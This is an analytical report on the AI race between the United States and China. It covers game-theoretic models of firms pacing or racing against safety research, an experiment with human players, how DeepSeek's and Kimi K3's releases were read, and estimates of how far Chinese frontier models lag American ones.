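AI companies often have stronger models in their laboratories than the ones they sell. Two recent theoretical models examine what happens when each rival learns late what the other is doing. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written after Amodei and others had called for pacing that September, describes two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research moves forward at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its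 rival's.

Firms that care only about profit can sometimes keep each other from moving faster than safety research, because each knows that if it speeds up, the other will race as well. Hidden progress weakens this threat. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it, and rivals see the model only at deployment. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a larger lead before anyone responds.

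This example uses the numbers from one of the paper's illustrations and assumes a constant disaster rate of 0.9 per unit of time whenever capability is ahead of safety. For each unit of starting profit, pacing forever is worth 0.40 to a firm. Racing is worth about 0.34 if the rival joins in at once, and about 0.42 if the rival never finds out. Racing is therefore worth more than pacing only if the rival takes longer than about 0.6 units of time to join in. In that time, a firm at full speed advances by 0.6 units of capability and a pacing firm by 0.3.

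With the other numbers unchanged, a disaster rate below 0.5 leads to racing however short the delay is. At a rate of 1 or more, pacing can hold however long the delay is, because even undetected cheating is too dangerous to be worthwhile. The delay determines whether pacing can hold only when the rate is between these values. But mutual racing is also stable at any delay, meaning that neither firm gains by slowing down alone.

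Neither firm in this model is mistaken about the other. Even a laboratory with a sensible view of its rival may be unable to slow down if it would learn of cheating too late. The model also suggests how a misreading could start a race. In the arrangement that sustains pacing, each firm starts racing as soon as it sees anything inconsistent with pacing by the other. Firms in the model never misread what they see, but a real company could mistake an ordinary product release for proof of a hidden program and start racing as if its rival had cheated.

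An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), instead considers firms that may not know whether their rival has stopped. In its model, two firms advance until they choose to stop for good, and the danger ends only when both have stopped. If news that a firm has stopped travels too slowly, both may race forever, in which case disaster is certain, but it is still possible that both will stop.

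The authors then suppose that each firm suspects the other might be the kind that never stops. This is a belief about the rival's intentions, not its capability. With the paper's illustrative values and news that takes two units of time to arrive on average, a firm keeps racing if it sees less than about a 9% chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop, and so does the rival if it thinks the same. Above about 17%, two reasonable firms are unlikely to race forever. Between the two figures, either outcome is possible.

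Two reasonable firms that wrongly put the chance below 9% would act as if they were right, and both would race to a disaster that neither wanted. In this example, racing is the only outcome only if the firms are very pessimistic about each other. But the numbers are illustrative, and a disaster would arrive after only one unit of time on average if the firms kept racing, which gives both a strong reason to stop.

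Faster news doesn't always help either. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may wait to find out before stopping itself. When trust is fairly low, faster news can therefore break an arrangement in which both firms stop at once. If news becomes faster still, stopping becomes attractive again, because the other firm will quickly follow.

### An experiment with human players

All these results depend on competitors who calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how ordinary people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away.

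The race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won 100 units of the game's currency. But players who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

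The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. Players did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. People's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, leaving out the first round. The clearest was that players responded to their rival's last move. When the two players were level and a player had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by about 84% (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). This effect was about as strong when the analysis accounted for players' first-round choices.

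The effect of position, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26% (a coefficient of −0.296, p = 0.048). This result is barely significant at the usual 5% level, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out first-round choices (−0.238, p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the paper's coefficients add up to a small effect in the opposite direction, with leaders slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

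The game's rules make position hard to separate from past behavior. A player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival, so anyone one step behind had faced a rival who had chosen Unsafe two more times than they had. Such a player may have feared losing, or may have been retaliating for the rival's earlier moves. The researchers caution that their figures show associations, not the causal effect of one round on the next. They also kept the competition the same in every group, so they can't say how much less risk people would have taken without a rival.

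The experiment tests misperception only indirectly, because each player could see the rival's actual last move, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. People may well react to a false report of a rival's move as they would to a real one, and the results suggest that a report of a rival cutting corners could matter more than a report of it being close. This is a guess, because no player in the experiment was misinformed. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a disaster in the race models harms everyone. A direct test of overestimation would tell some players that their rival was closer than it really was and compare their choices with those of players who knew the truth.

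## How was DeepSeek's 2025 model read, and was the reading right?

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. In the company's own tests, reported in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best American models at the time. It led on some mathematics and programming tests, trailed both on factual questions in English, and came slightly behind Claude on software engineering.

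DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, so that it works through a problem at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method, a kind of reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. An experimental version called R1-Zero went through this training without first imitating worked solutions. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, so DeepSeek added other kinds of training to produce R1.

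OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 about four months later, and anyone could download it. The week after R1's release, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that it essentially replicated o1, with similar results.

### The last week of January 2025

On 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI laboratories use, fell by about 17%. The day before, the investor Marc Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". President Trump said the release should be a "wake-up call" for American industry, but added that cheaper methods would be good if the claims about cost were true. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised what R1 could do for its price, promised much better models and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's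 Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*, which covered Amodei's essay, described "hysteria" in the industry and the financial markets.

Amodei found the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". Many people assumed that if good models had become cheap to train, AI companies would buy fewer chips. He replied that companies put whatever they save into training better models. The fall also doesn't show that investors expected China to win. They could have sold because they expected all AI companies, including American ones, to need fewer chips.

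The comparison with Sputnik was apt in one way. Sputnik was good evidence that the Soviet Union could build a large rocket, but poor evidence of how many missiles would follow. R1 was likewise good evidence that DeepSeek could build a reasoning model, but much weaker evidence of what the work had cost, which chips DeepSeek owned, or whether the American lead was over.

### What the six million dollars covers

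The figure of under $6 million is for V3, not R1, and DeepSeek had published it a month before the panic. The company multiplied the hours its chips had run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market.

| Stage of training | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
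| Training to handle longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

This figure covers only the final training of V3. DeepSeek stated in the same report that it had left out its earlier research and its experiments with designs, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries, and it is based on an assumed rent for the chips rather than their purchase price. DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning, and the $10,000 listed for post-training is very unlikely to include the cost of making that model.

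Amodei accepted the figure as the cost of one training run but objected to the popular claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, and that both DeepSeek and its American rivals spent far more on research than on any single model. The claim compared the cost of one training run with the spending of whole companies, a mismatch like the one behind the three-to-one missile ratio of 1959.

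Amodei also thought V3's cost was roughly what people should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year, so matching a year-old American model should cost about a quarter as much. He judged that V3 was weaker than those models by about as much as halving the training budget would explain, so a cost eight times lower would be normal. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was about five times cheaper, and if it cost $50 million, about nine times. Either ratio is far below the hundreds or thousands that the popular claim implied. Readers cannot check Amodei's further claim that V3 probably fell short of the trend, because he withheld Sonnet's exact cost.

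The reported number of chip hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to predict that a model like V3 would need about 2.5 million hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. The same formulas give a cost of only $2.9 million because they assume cheaper computing. The calculation can't confirm how much text DeepSeek used, and Amodei notes that outsiders can't verify it.

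Mistakes about the figure have persisted. In 2026, SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* still said that DeepSeek had created R1 in two months for less than $6 million. Both numbers are for V3, and the two months cover only its pre-training. A passage in *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), an academic comparison, sets $5–6 million for V3 against about $100 million for GPT-4o without mentioning the costs DeepSeek left out of its figure.

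*DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on testing AI research tools, contains an error in the other direction. It presents an automated fact-check of a sentence about V3's cost as an example of a correct one. The fact-check correctly identified that the sentence overstated the chip hours a thousandfold, but it also called the $5.6 million a "community-derived estimate" rather than DeepSeek's own, although DeepSeek gives the figure in both a table and the text of its report.

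### How good the models were

Amodei estimated that V3 came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older. He was writing about two months after DeepSeek trained V3 and nine to twelve months after Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he said was still much better at practical programming. Amodei ran a competing company, so he had a reason to play DeepSeek down. But he was also arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and a strong DeepSeek helped his case. His estimate fits reasonably well with DeepSeek's own report, in which V3 matches the American models on many tests and trails them on some.

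R1 was closer to the American frontier than V3 was, and people who called it a match for OpenAI's o1 were roughly right. The mistake was to assume that later models would be just as close. Amodei explained that reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, so even a little spending brought large gains. For a short time, any company with a strong base model could produce a good reasoning model cheaply. He expected this to end quickly as the leaders spent more.

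The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's models later that year. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025 by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of 19 benchmarks. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, of which the American model solved over 20% more. One American model performed similarly to DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less to run on average.

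This evaluation can't show whether R1 matched o1 in January, because the American models included GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. But CAISI also tested V3.1, a newer DeepSeek model, which was also behind. As Amodei had predicted, DeepSeek had not kept up with the American leaders. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, claimed the results showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind". That overstates the gap, since CAISI itself called DeepSeek a leading developer, and it shows that officials can also have reasons to understate a rival's progress.

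### Which chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s. American export controls allowed Nvidia to sell these chips to China until October 2023, so Amodei thought DeepSeek had probably received its H800s legally. SAN's reporter was therefore probably wrong, at least about the reported training of V3, to write that the company had used chips "it wasn't even supposed to have".

The rest of DeepSeek's chip stock remains disputed. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, reported that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. Amodei repeated this but said he could not be certain it was true. The export controls had banned shipments of H100s to China from the start, so any that DeepSeek had must have been smuggled. H20s were still legal to export when Amodei wrote. Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied fully with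 the controls.

Amodei added to the confusion by saying in some interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, the most restricted of the three types of chip. He corrected this in a footnote to his essay.

If DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, they cost about $1 billion by Amodei's estimate, or $20,000 each. At that price, the cluster that trained V3 would have cost around $41 million and made up about 4% of the total. Amodei guessed that the leading American companies had only two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek. Having that many chips would make V3 less impressive as an example of efficiency, but it would make DeepSeek a more serious competitor, because it could do more after V3. People who thought that DeepSeek had managed with very few chips may have overestimated its efficiency and underestimated its resources.

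### First too low, then too high

Before January 2025, many Americans had underrated Chinese laboratories. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some experts put the United States three or more years ahead (Chow 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). That estimate may have been right at the time, but it was badly out of date by the end of 2024.

The timing of the market's fall is better evidence that people had not been paying attention. Amodei considered V3 the real innovation and wrote that people should have noticed it a month earlier. V3's cost did not change in January. He suspected that R1 attracted so much attention partly because users could read its reasoning, whereas o1 showed them only the final answer.

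People who find they have underrated a rival should raise their estimate, but they can't know from the surprise alone how far to raise it. In DeepSeek's case, some people went from thinking China could not keep up to thinking it could match American companies for a tiny fraction of their spending. Trump and Altman were more careful in public than many investors and commentators. Trump qualified the claims about cost with an "if", and Altman expected OpenAI to stay ahead.

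Much of the alarm was justified. A Chinese company had reproduced a new American method within months, published the result and explained how. Amodei thought V3's cost was in line with the trend, but he called it "geopolitically significant" that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected saving. American users and businesses also had good reason to expect more competition. By CAISI's count, downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 and found it the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, though still about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

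### Kimi K3 in July 2026

On 16 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. The next day, *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) opened by saying that the commanding American lead was "gone". Within a week, Chow wrote that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks".

There was some evidence for this. Kimi K3 came first in front-end coding, which means building the visible parts of websites, on Arena, a widely followed ranking. Judges preferred its work in about 76% of head-to-head comparisons on average, against roughly 58% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. In Arena's broader text ranking, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been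 Anthropic's flagship until June. That result alone would put the lead at a few weeks.

Other results were less flattering. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (Scaling01, 2026) reported that, on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself had published, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Fable 5 on only 12. On 23 July, British and American government testers reported that Kimi K3 was significantly below the latest frontier models in cyber tasks (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A Semafor columnist, in *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*, summed up the early technical verdict after a week as "meh". He compared benchmarks to take-home tests, which are fairly easy to cheat on, and added that Kimi K3 used far more tokens than its American counterparts, which offset its apparent efficiency.

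The best-known composite ranking, by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, placed Kimi K3 third in the world in July. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Kimi K3 had come out shortly before a wave of American releases, so in July it was competing with models that their makers were about to replace. Axios had warned of this on 17 July, saying that GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 might restore some of the American lead. Ninth place could also mislead, because a rank doesn't show how far apart the scores are, and one company can hold several places.

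In *On Kimi K3*, a blog post from the first days after the release, Thezvi estimated that the model was at least four months behind the best closed American models, and probably six. He also noted that its preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. Amodei had made a similar point about V3's cost. Both times, people mistook a result that fitted the trend for a break from it.

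How Moonshot made Kimi K3 is disputed too. The White House claimed that the company had distilled it from Fable, meaning it was trained on Fable's outputs. Some experts doubted this, and Thezvi thought distillation was part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it. If Moonshot relied heavily on distillation, its progress would depend partly on American models continuing to improve, and Kimi K3 would be weaker evidence that China could take the lead.

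As with DeepSeek, some of the alarm was justified. Kimi K3 did better on the cyber tests than GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, and set a new high for open-weight models. Its safeguards did nothing to stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A model several months behind the frontier can still be dangerous if anyone can download it, regardless of who is ahead.

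### David Sacks and the case against regulation

Commentators cited Kimi K3 in support of different complaints. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and until recently the White House's "AI czar", said that it showed "how you lose the AI race". *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) lists other reactions from the first day. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy, and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, questioned why American companies were spending a trillion dollars when Chinese ones were spending much less.

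Sacks argued that the United States must not slow AI development with excessive rules, NDTV reported. In an open letter to him, Marcus agreed that China was closing the gap but denied that too much American regulation was the reason. Kimi K3's scores cannot be used to settle this disagreement because they measure the model, not the effect of American law.

Sacks had already reached his conclusion in June, before Kimi K3, when he warned against an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He argued that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. His estimate was reasonable, since in April CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. Correcting the exaggerated view of Kimi K3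 would have returned Sacks to a lead that he already considered too small to allow for such a regulator.

In September, after Amodei and Altman had called for pacing, Sacks told them to "go ahead" and slow down voluntarily. He still thought China was very unlikely to join a global agreement. But he pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were setting the frontier, and that customers would reward them for trading some power for reliability (Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*). So he was willing to see the leading companies slow down despite Chinese competition, as long as the government did not force them to.

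## How far behind the United States is China in frontier AI?

In June 2026, Sacks estimated that the United States led China by six to nine months. The broadest tests of that year, which covered many kinds of task, gave a similar result when converted into time, with the best published Chinese models about six to eight months behind the best American ones. Other figures range from two or three months to nine, and some reports put the gap at only 3%.

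A lag in months is the time between one side reaching a level of capability and the other reaching it. If a Chinese model from June performs as well as an American model from the previous December, the lag is six months. American models keep improving, so a six-month lag doesn't mean China will catch up in six months.

### The measurements

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rates models on its Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The data end in December 2025.

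A later comparison by Epoch AI covers open-weight models instead of Chinese ones. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. Epoch AI also reports that the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, a pace at which 8 points would take about seven months. The measured lag is probably shorter because the frontier moves in jumps. An open-weight model may match a score that a closed model first reached four months earlier, just as a newer closed model moves well ahead of both.

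CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields to estimate that DeepSeek V4, from April 2026, was about eight months behind the US frontier. It estimated a capability score for each model and a difficulty for each task from which models solved which tasks. A model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800, about the same as GPT-5 from August 2025, while OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260.

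CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of about six months. On cyber tasks alone, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of about four months.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result on cyber tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. For models from most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, put the lag for open models in general at 4 to 8 months,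 using other organizations' data.

Other estimates express the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index found that the best American model led by 2.7% in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By early October it had fallen to about 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

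In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch report that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article also forecast that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The forecast starts from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models and assumes that American companies will make their models harder to copy, but the article gives no calculation for the extra months.

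| Date | Measurer | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models on its index | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| December 2025 | AISI | Open and closed models, using outside data | 4 to 8 months |
| March 2026 | Stanford, in Business Today | Top model from each country | 2.7% |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and American models in five fields | About 8 months |
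| January to about May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months, or 8 points |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | Chinese and American models | 6% |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber tasks |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and closed models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | AISI and CAISI, published by NIST | Kimi K3 and leading American models in a simulated network attack | 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 |
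| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | Top Chinese and American models | About 3% |
| Reported November 2026 | Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| November 2026 | Artificial Analysis, in Tom's Hardware | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 | 47 points against 65 |
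| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Forecast for Chinese models | Up to 9 months |

CAISI's two overall figures are the best evidence on general capability, because they cover several fields and include tests that the developers had not seen. Epoch's figure for GLM-5.3 agrees with them. CAISI's lag fell from eight months in April to six in June, but this doesn't show a clear trend because the two figures are for models from different companies.

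CAISI's chart for DeepSeek V4 appeared to show American models pulling away. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* questioned the chart, pointing out that the gap on Artificial Analysis's index had stayed fairly steady and suggesting that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, which prevented it from dropping tests with unwelcome results, but it could still have chosen subjects in which American models were likely to do well.

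### Small in percent, large in months

Suppose that the best American model scores 90% on a test and a year later its successor scores 93%. A Chinese model that reaches 90% on the day the successor comes out is both 3 points and 12 months behind. A year of progress raises the score very little because only a few hard questions remain, but the Chinese model makes ten mistakes for every seven the American one makes.

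Results for DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 show how much the choice of tests matters. The averages below come from the scores that CAISI published.

| Tests in the average | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 | V4 is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics contests | 98% | 96% | 2% |
| All nine benchmarks | 87% | 72% | 17% |
| Cyber tasks, abstract reasoning and an unpublished programming test | 76% | 41% | 46% |

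Someone could honestly report any of these percentages for the same two models in the same month. CAISI's method avoids much of the problem because it accounts for the difficulty of each task. By its scores, GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4's odds of solving a given task. If V4 had a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance, a difference of 43 points. On an easier task that V4 had a 90% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 99% chance, a difference of only 9 points.

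Percentage gaps on the Epoch index are misleading, even though the index has no ceiling of 100, because its zero is arbitrary. At 14 to 15 points a year, a seven-month lag equals about 8 to 9 points. GPT-5.5 scores roughly 158, so a model 8.5 points behind it is about 5% lower. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the models would be the same, but the 8.5-point gap would become about 15%.

News reports of Bloomberg Intelligence's figures do not explain how it calculates them. The fall from 9% to 3% could mean that Chinese models were catching up, or that both countries' models were getting close to full marks on the tests it uses. On Artificial Analysis's index, the gap widened. In August, GLM-5.3 scored 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63, a gap of 5%, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By late November, the best Chinese model was 28% below the best American one.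 New American releases account for part of the increase, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests, adding some on which Chinese models do worse.

Months are a better unit, but if the frontier speeds up, a seven-month lag covers more capability than it did before. The measurements are also imprecise. Epoch's range for DeepSeek V3.2, from December 2025, is 141 to 147 points, which is about five months of progress at the frontier. So an estimated lag of seven months for a single model could easily be wrong by two or three months.

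### Why a Chinese model can look closer than it is

Developers choose which results to publish. On the tests DeepSeek selected, V4 looked about as good as American models that were two months old, a lag six months shorter than on CAISI's tests. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. But on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting a working program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

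Companies can also tune a model to public benchmarks by training it on material that resembles the questions. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says Chinese developers have a strong incentive to do this because their benchmark scores directly affect their share prices and help them raise money. But it describes mild tuning as standard across much of the industry, and many companies buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind. Tuning therefore makes China look closer only if Chinese companies do more of it than American ones.

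CAISI's scores are consistent with that but don't prove it. V4 was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on a well-known public programming test and 34 points behind on PortBench. But PortBench may simply be harder, and the mathematics contests show that harder tests reveal larger gaps.

People also mistake one strong result for general parity. After Kimi K3 did well in some rankings in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". He argued that the model had overturned the conventional view that China was six to eight months behind, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. That same month, Kimi K3 got about half as far as the leading American models on a test of writing software exploits.

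AISI's cyber results were also overinterpreted. The technology executive Srinivas Padmanabhuni told NDTV that the gap was "collapsing exponentially" and that soon "there won't be a gap at all". AISI had warned that its results did not apply to other capabilities and did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in cyber skill that two American models had made in April.

### What public tests leave out

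Several of these comparisons use open-weight models to represent all Chinese models. In late 2025 this made almost no difference. On Epoch's index, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, available only through Alibaba's service, scored 145.28, and the company's best open-weight model scored 145.26. The approach may be less reliable now, because Alibaba sells the largest version of Qwen 4 only as a service, and Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk. If the best Chinese models stay closed, comparisons limited to open-weight models will exaggerate China's lag.

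Companies in both countries also have models that nobody outside can test. If American and Chinese companies took equally long to release a finished model, the delays would cancel out. But if American companies usually held a model for four months and Chinese companies for one, a public lag of seven months would mean a true lag of ten. If Chinese companies held theirs longer than American companies did, the true lag would be shorter than the public one. Nobody outside the companies has reliable figures for either delay, and both could vary from model to model.

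Test results also depend on how testers run the models. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't look for the settings that would get the most out of them. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5 to 10% lower, a difference larger than the gap on those tests. CAISI also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, which ordinary users can't do, to measure the most the models could do. For someone who wants help with a cyberattack, the practical gap between a guarded American model and an unguarded Chinese one is therefore smaller than the measured gap in skill.

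### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's answers, is cheaper than working out good answers from scratch. Anthropic says that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did this through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

A model that learns a skill by training on another model's answers does have that skill. But it may be weaker in areas those answers didn't cover, and general benchmarks could then overstate its breadth. The Decoder suggests this explains Kimi K3's poor cyber results. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking help, so anyone copying its models would collect few such answers. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading American models did so in an average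 of 20.

This explanation is plausible, but GLM-5.2 does not fit it. CAISI found that model closer to the frontier on cyber tasks than overall. Z.ai may have relied less on copying, and it isn't among the companies in Anthropic's complaint. The jump in American models' cyber skill in April 2026 would also explain much of Kimi K3's deficit without any distillation, since any model still at the early-2026 level would have fallen far behind.

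### Chips and export controls

American export controls bar Nvidia's best chips from China, so Chinese companies have less computing power for training models, trying out ideas and serving customers. Qian regards the supply of advanced chips and memory as the main limit on Chinese computing power. Less than two days after Kimi K3's release, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it was running short of capacity.

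Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 16 times as much computation to train as Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's model of November 2025, and that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, took more than a hundred times as much. Yet Kimi scored 145 on the index, compared with 150 for GPT-5 and 147 for Grok 4. Epoch calls its computing estimates for the two American models speculative, and the margins of error are wide enough that Kimi and Grok 4 could be level. Even so, the lag is much smaller than the difference in computing might suggest. Each further increase in computing brings less improvement, Chinese companies have had to use their chips efficiently, and distillation may have spared them some of the work.

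Chinese companies' supply of chips tightened again in the autumn of 2026, when the US Commerce Department made it harder for them to keep renting Nvidia chips in data centers elsewhere in Asia. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported that Z.ai had postponed releases as a result, and Bloomberg found that data centers in the region now had idle chips. There are also illegal ways to get chips. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of using GB300s, advanced Nvidia chips covered by US export controls.

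Chinese chips cannot yet fully replace Nvidia's. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin, depending on the work. The Huawei chip also has half the memory and reads it at about a fifth of the speed. China could make up some of the difference by using many more chips, if it can manufacture enough. Software is another obstacle. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese research academy for information technology, told an interviewer that domestic chips often run on different software systems, so developers lose time adapting their models. DeepSeek faces this problem now as it moves from Nvidia's software to Huawei's.

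None of this shows how many months of the lag are due to export controls, because nobody can observe how Chinese companies would have done with all the chips they wanted. New restrictions probably take time to have an effect, since a company trains a model well before releasing it, so the rules of late 2026 may matter more for the models of 2027. The rules could also slow Chinese companies more if defenses against distillation improve, because companies that are short of chips have the most to gain from copying.

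### Does a faster leader pull its rival along?

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the faster the United States develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have it too, because knowledge about AI leaks. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Meta released the weights of its Llama models, and DeepSeek built small versions of R1 on them. Companies that publish nothing can still lose knowledge through distillation, departing staff or theft. Even when a company keeps its methods secret, releasing a model shows rivals that the approach works. OpenAI said little about how it had made o1, but DeepSeek released R1 about four months later.

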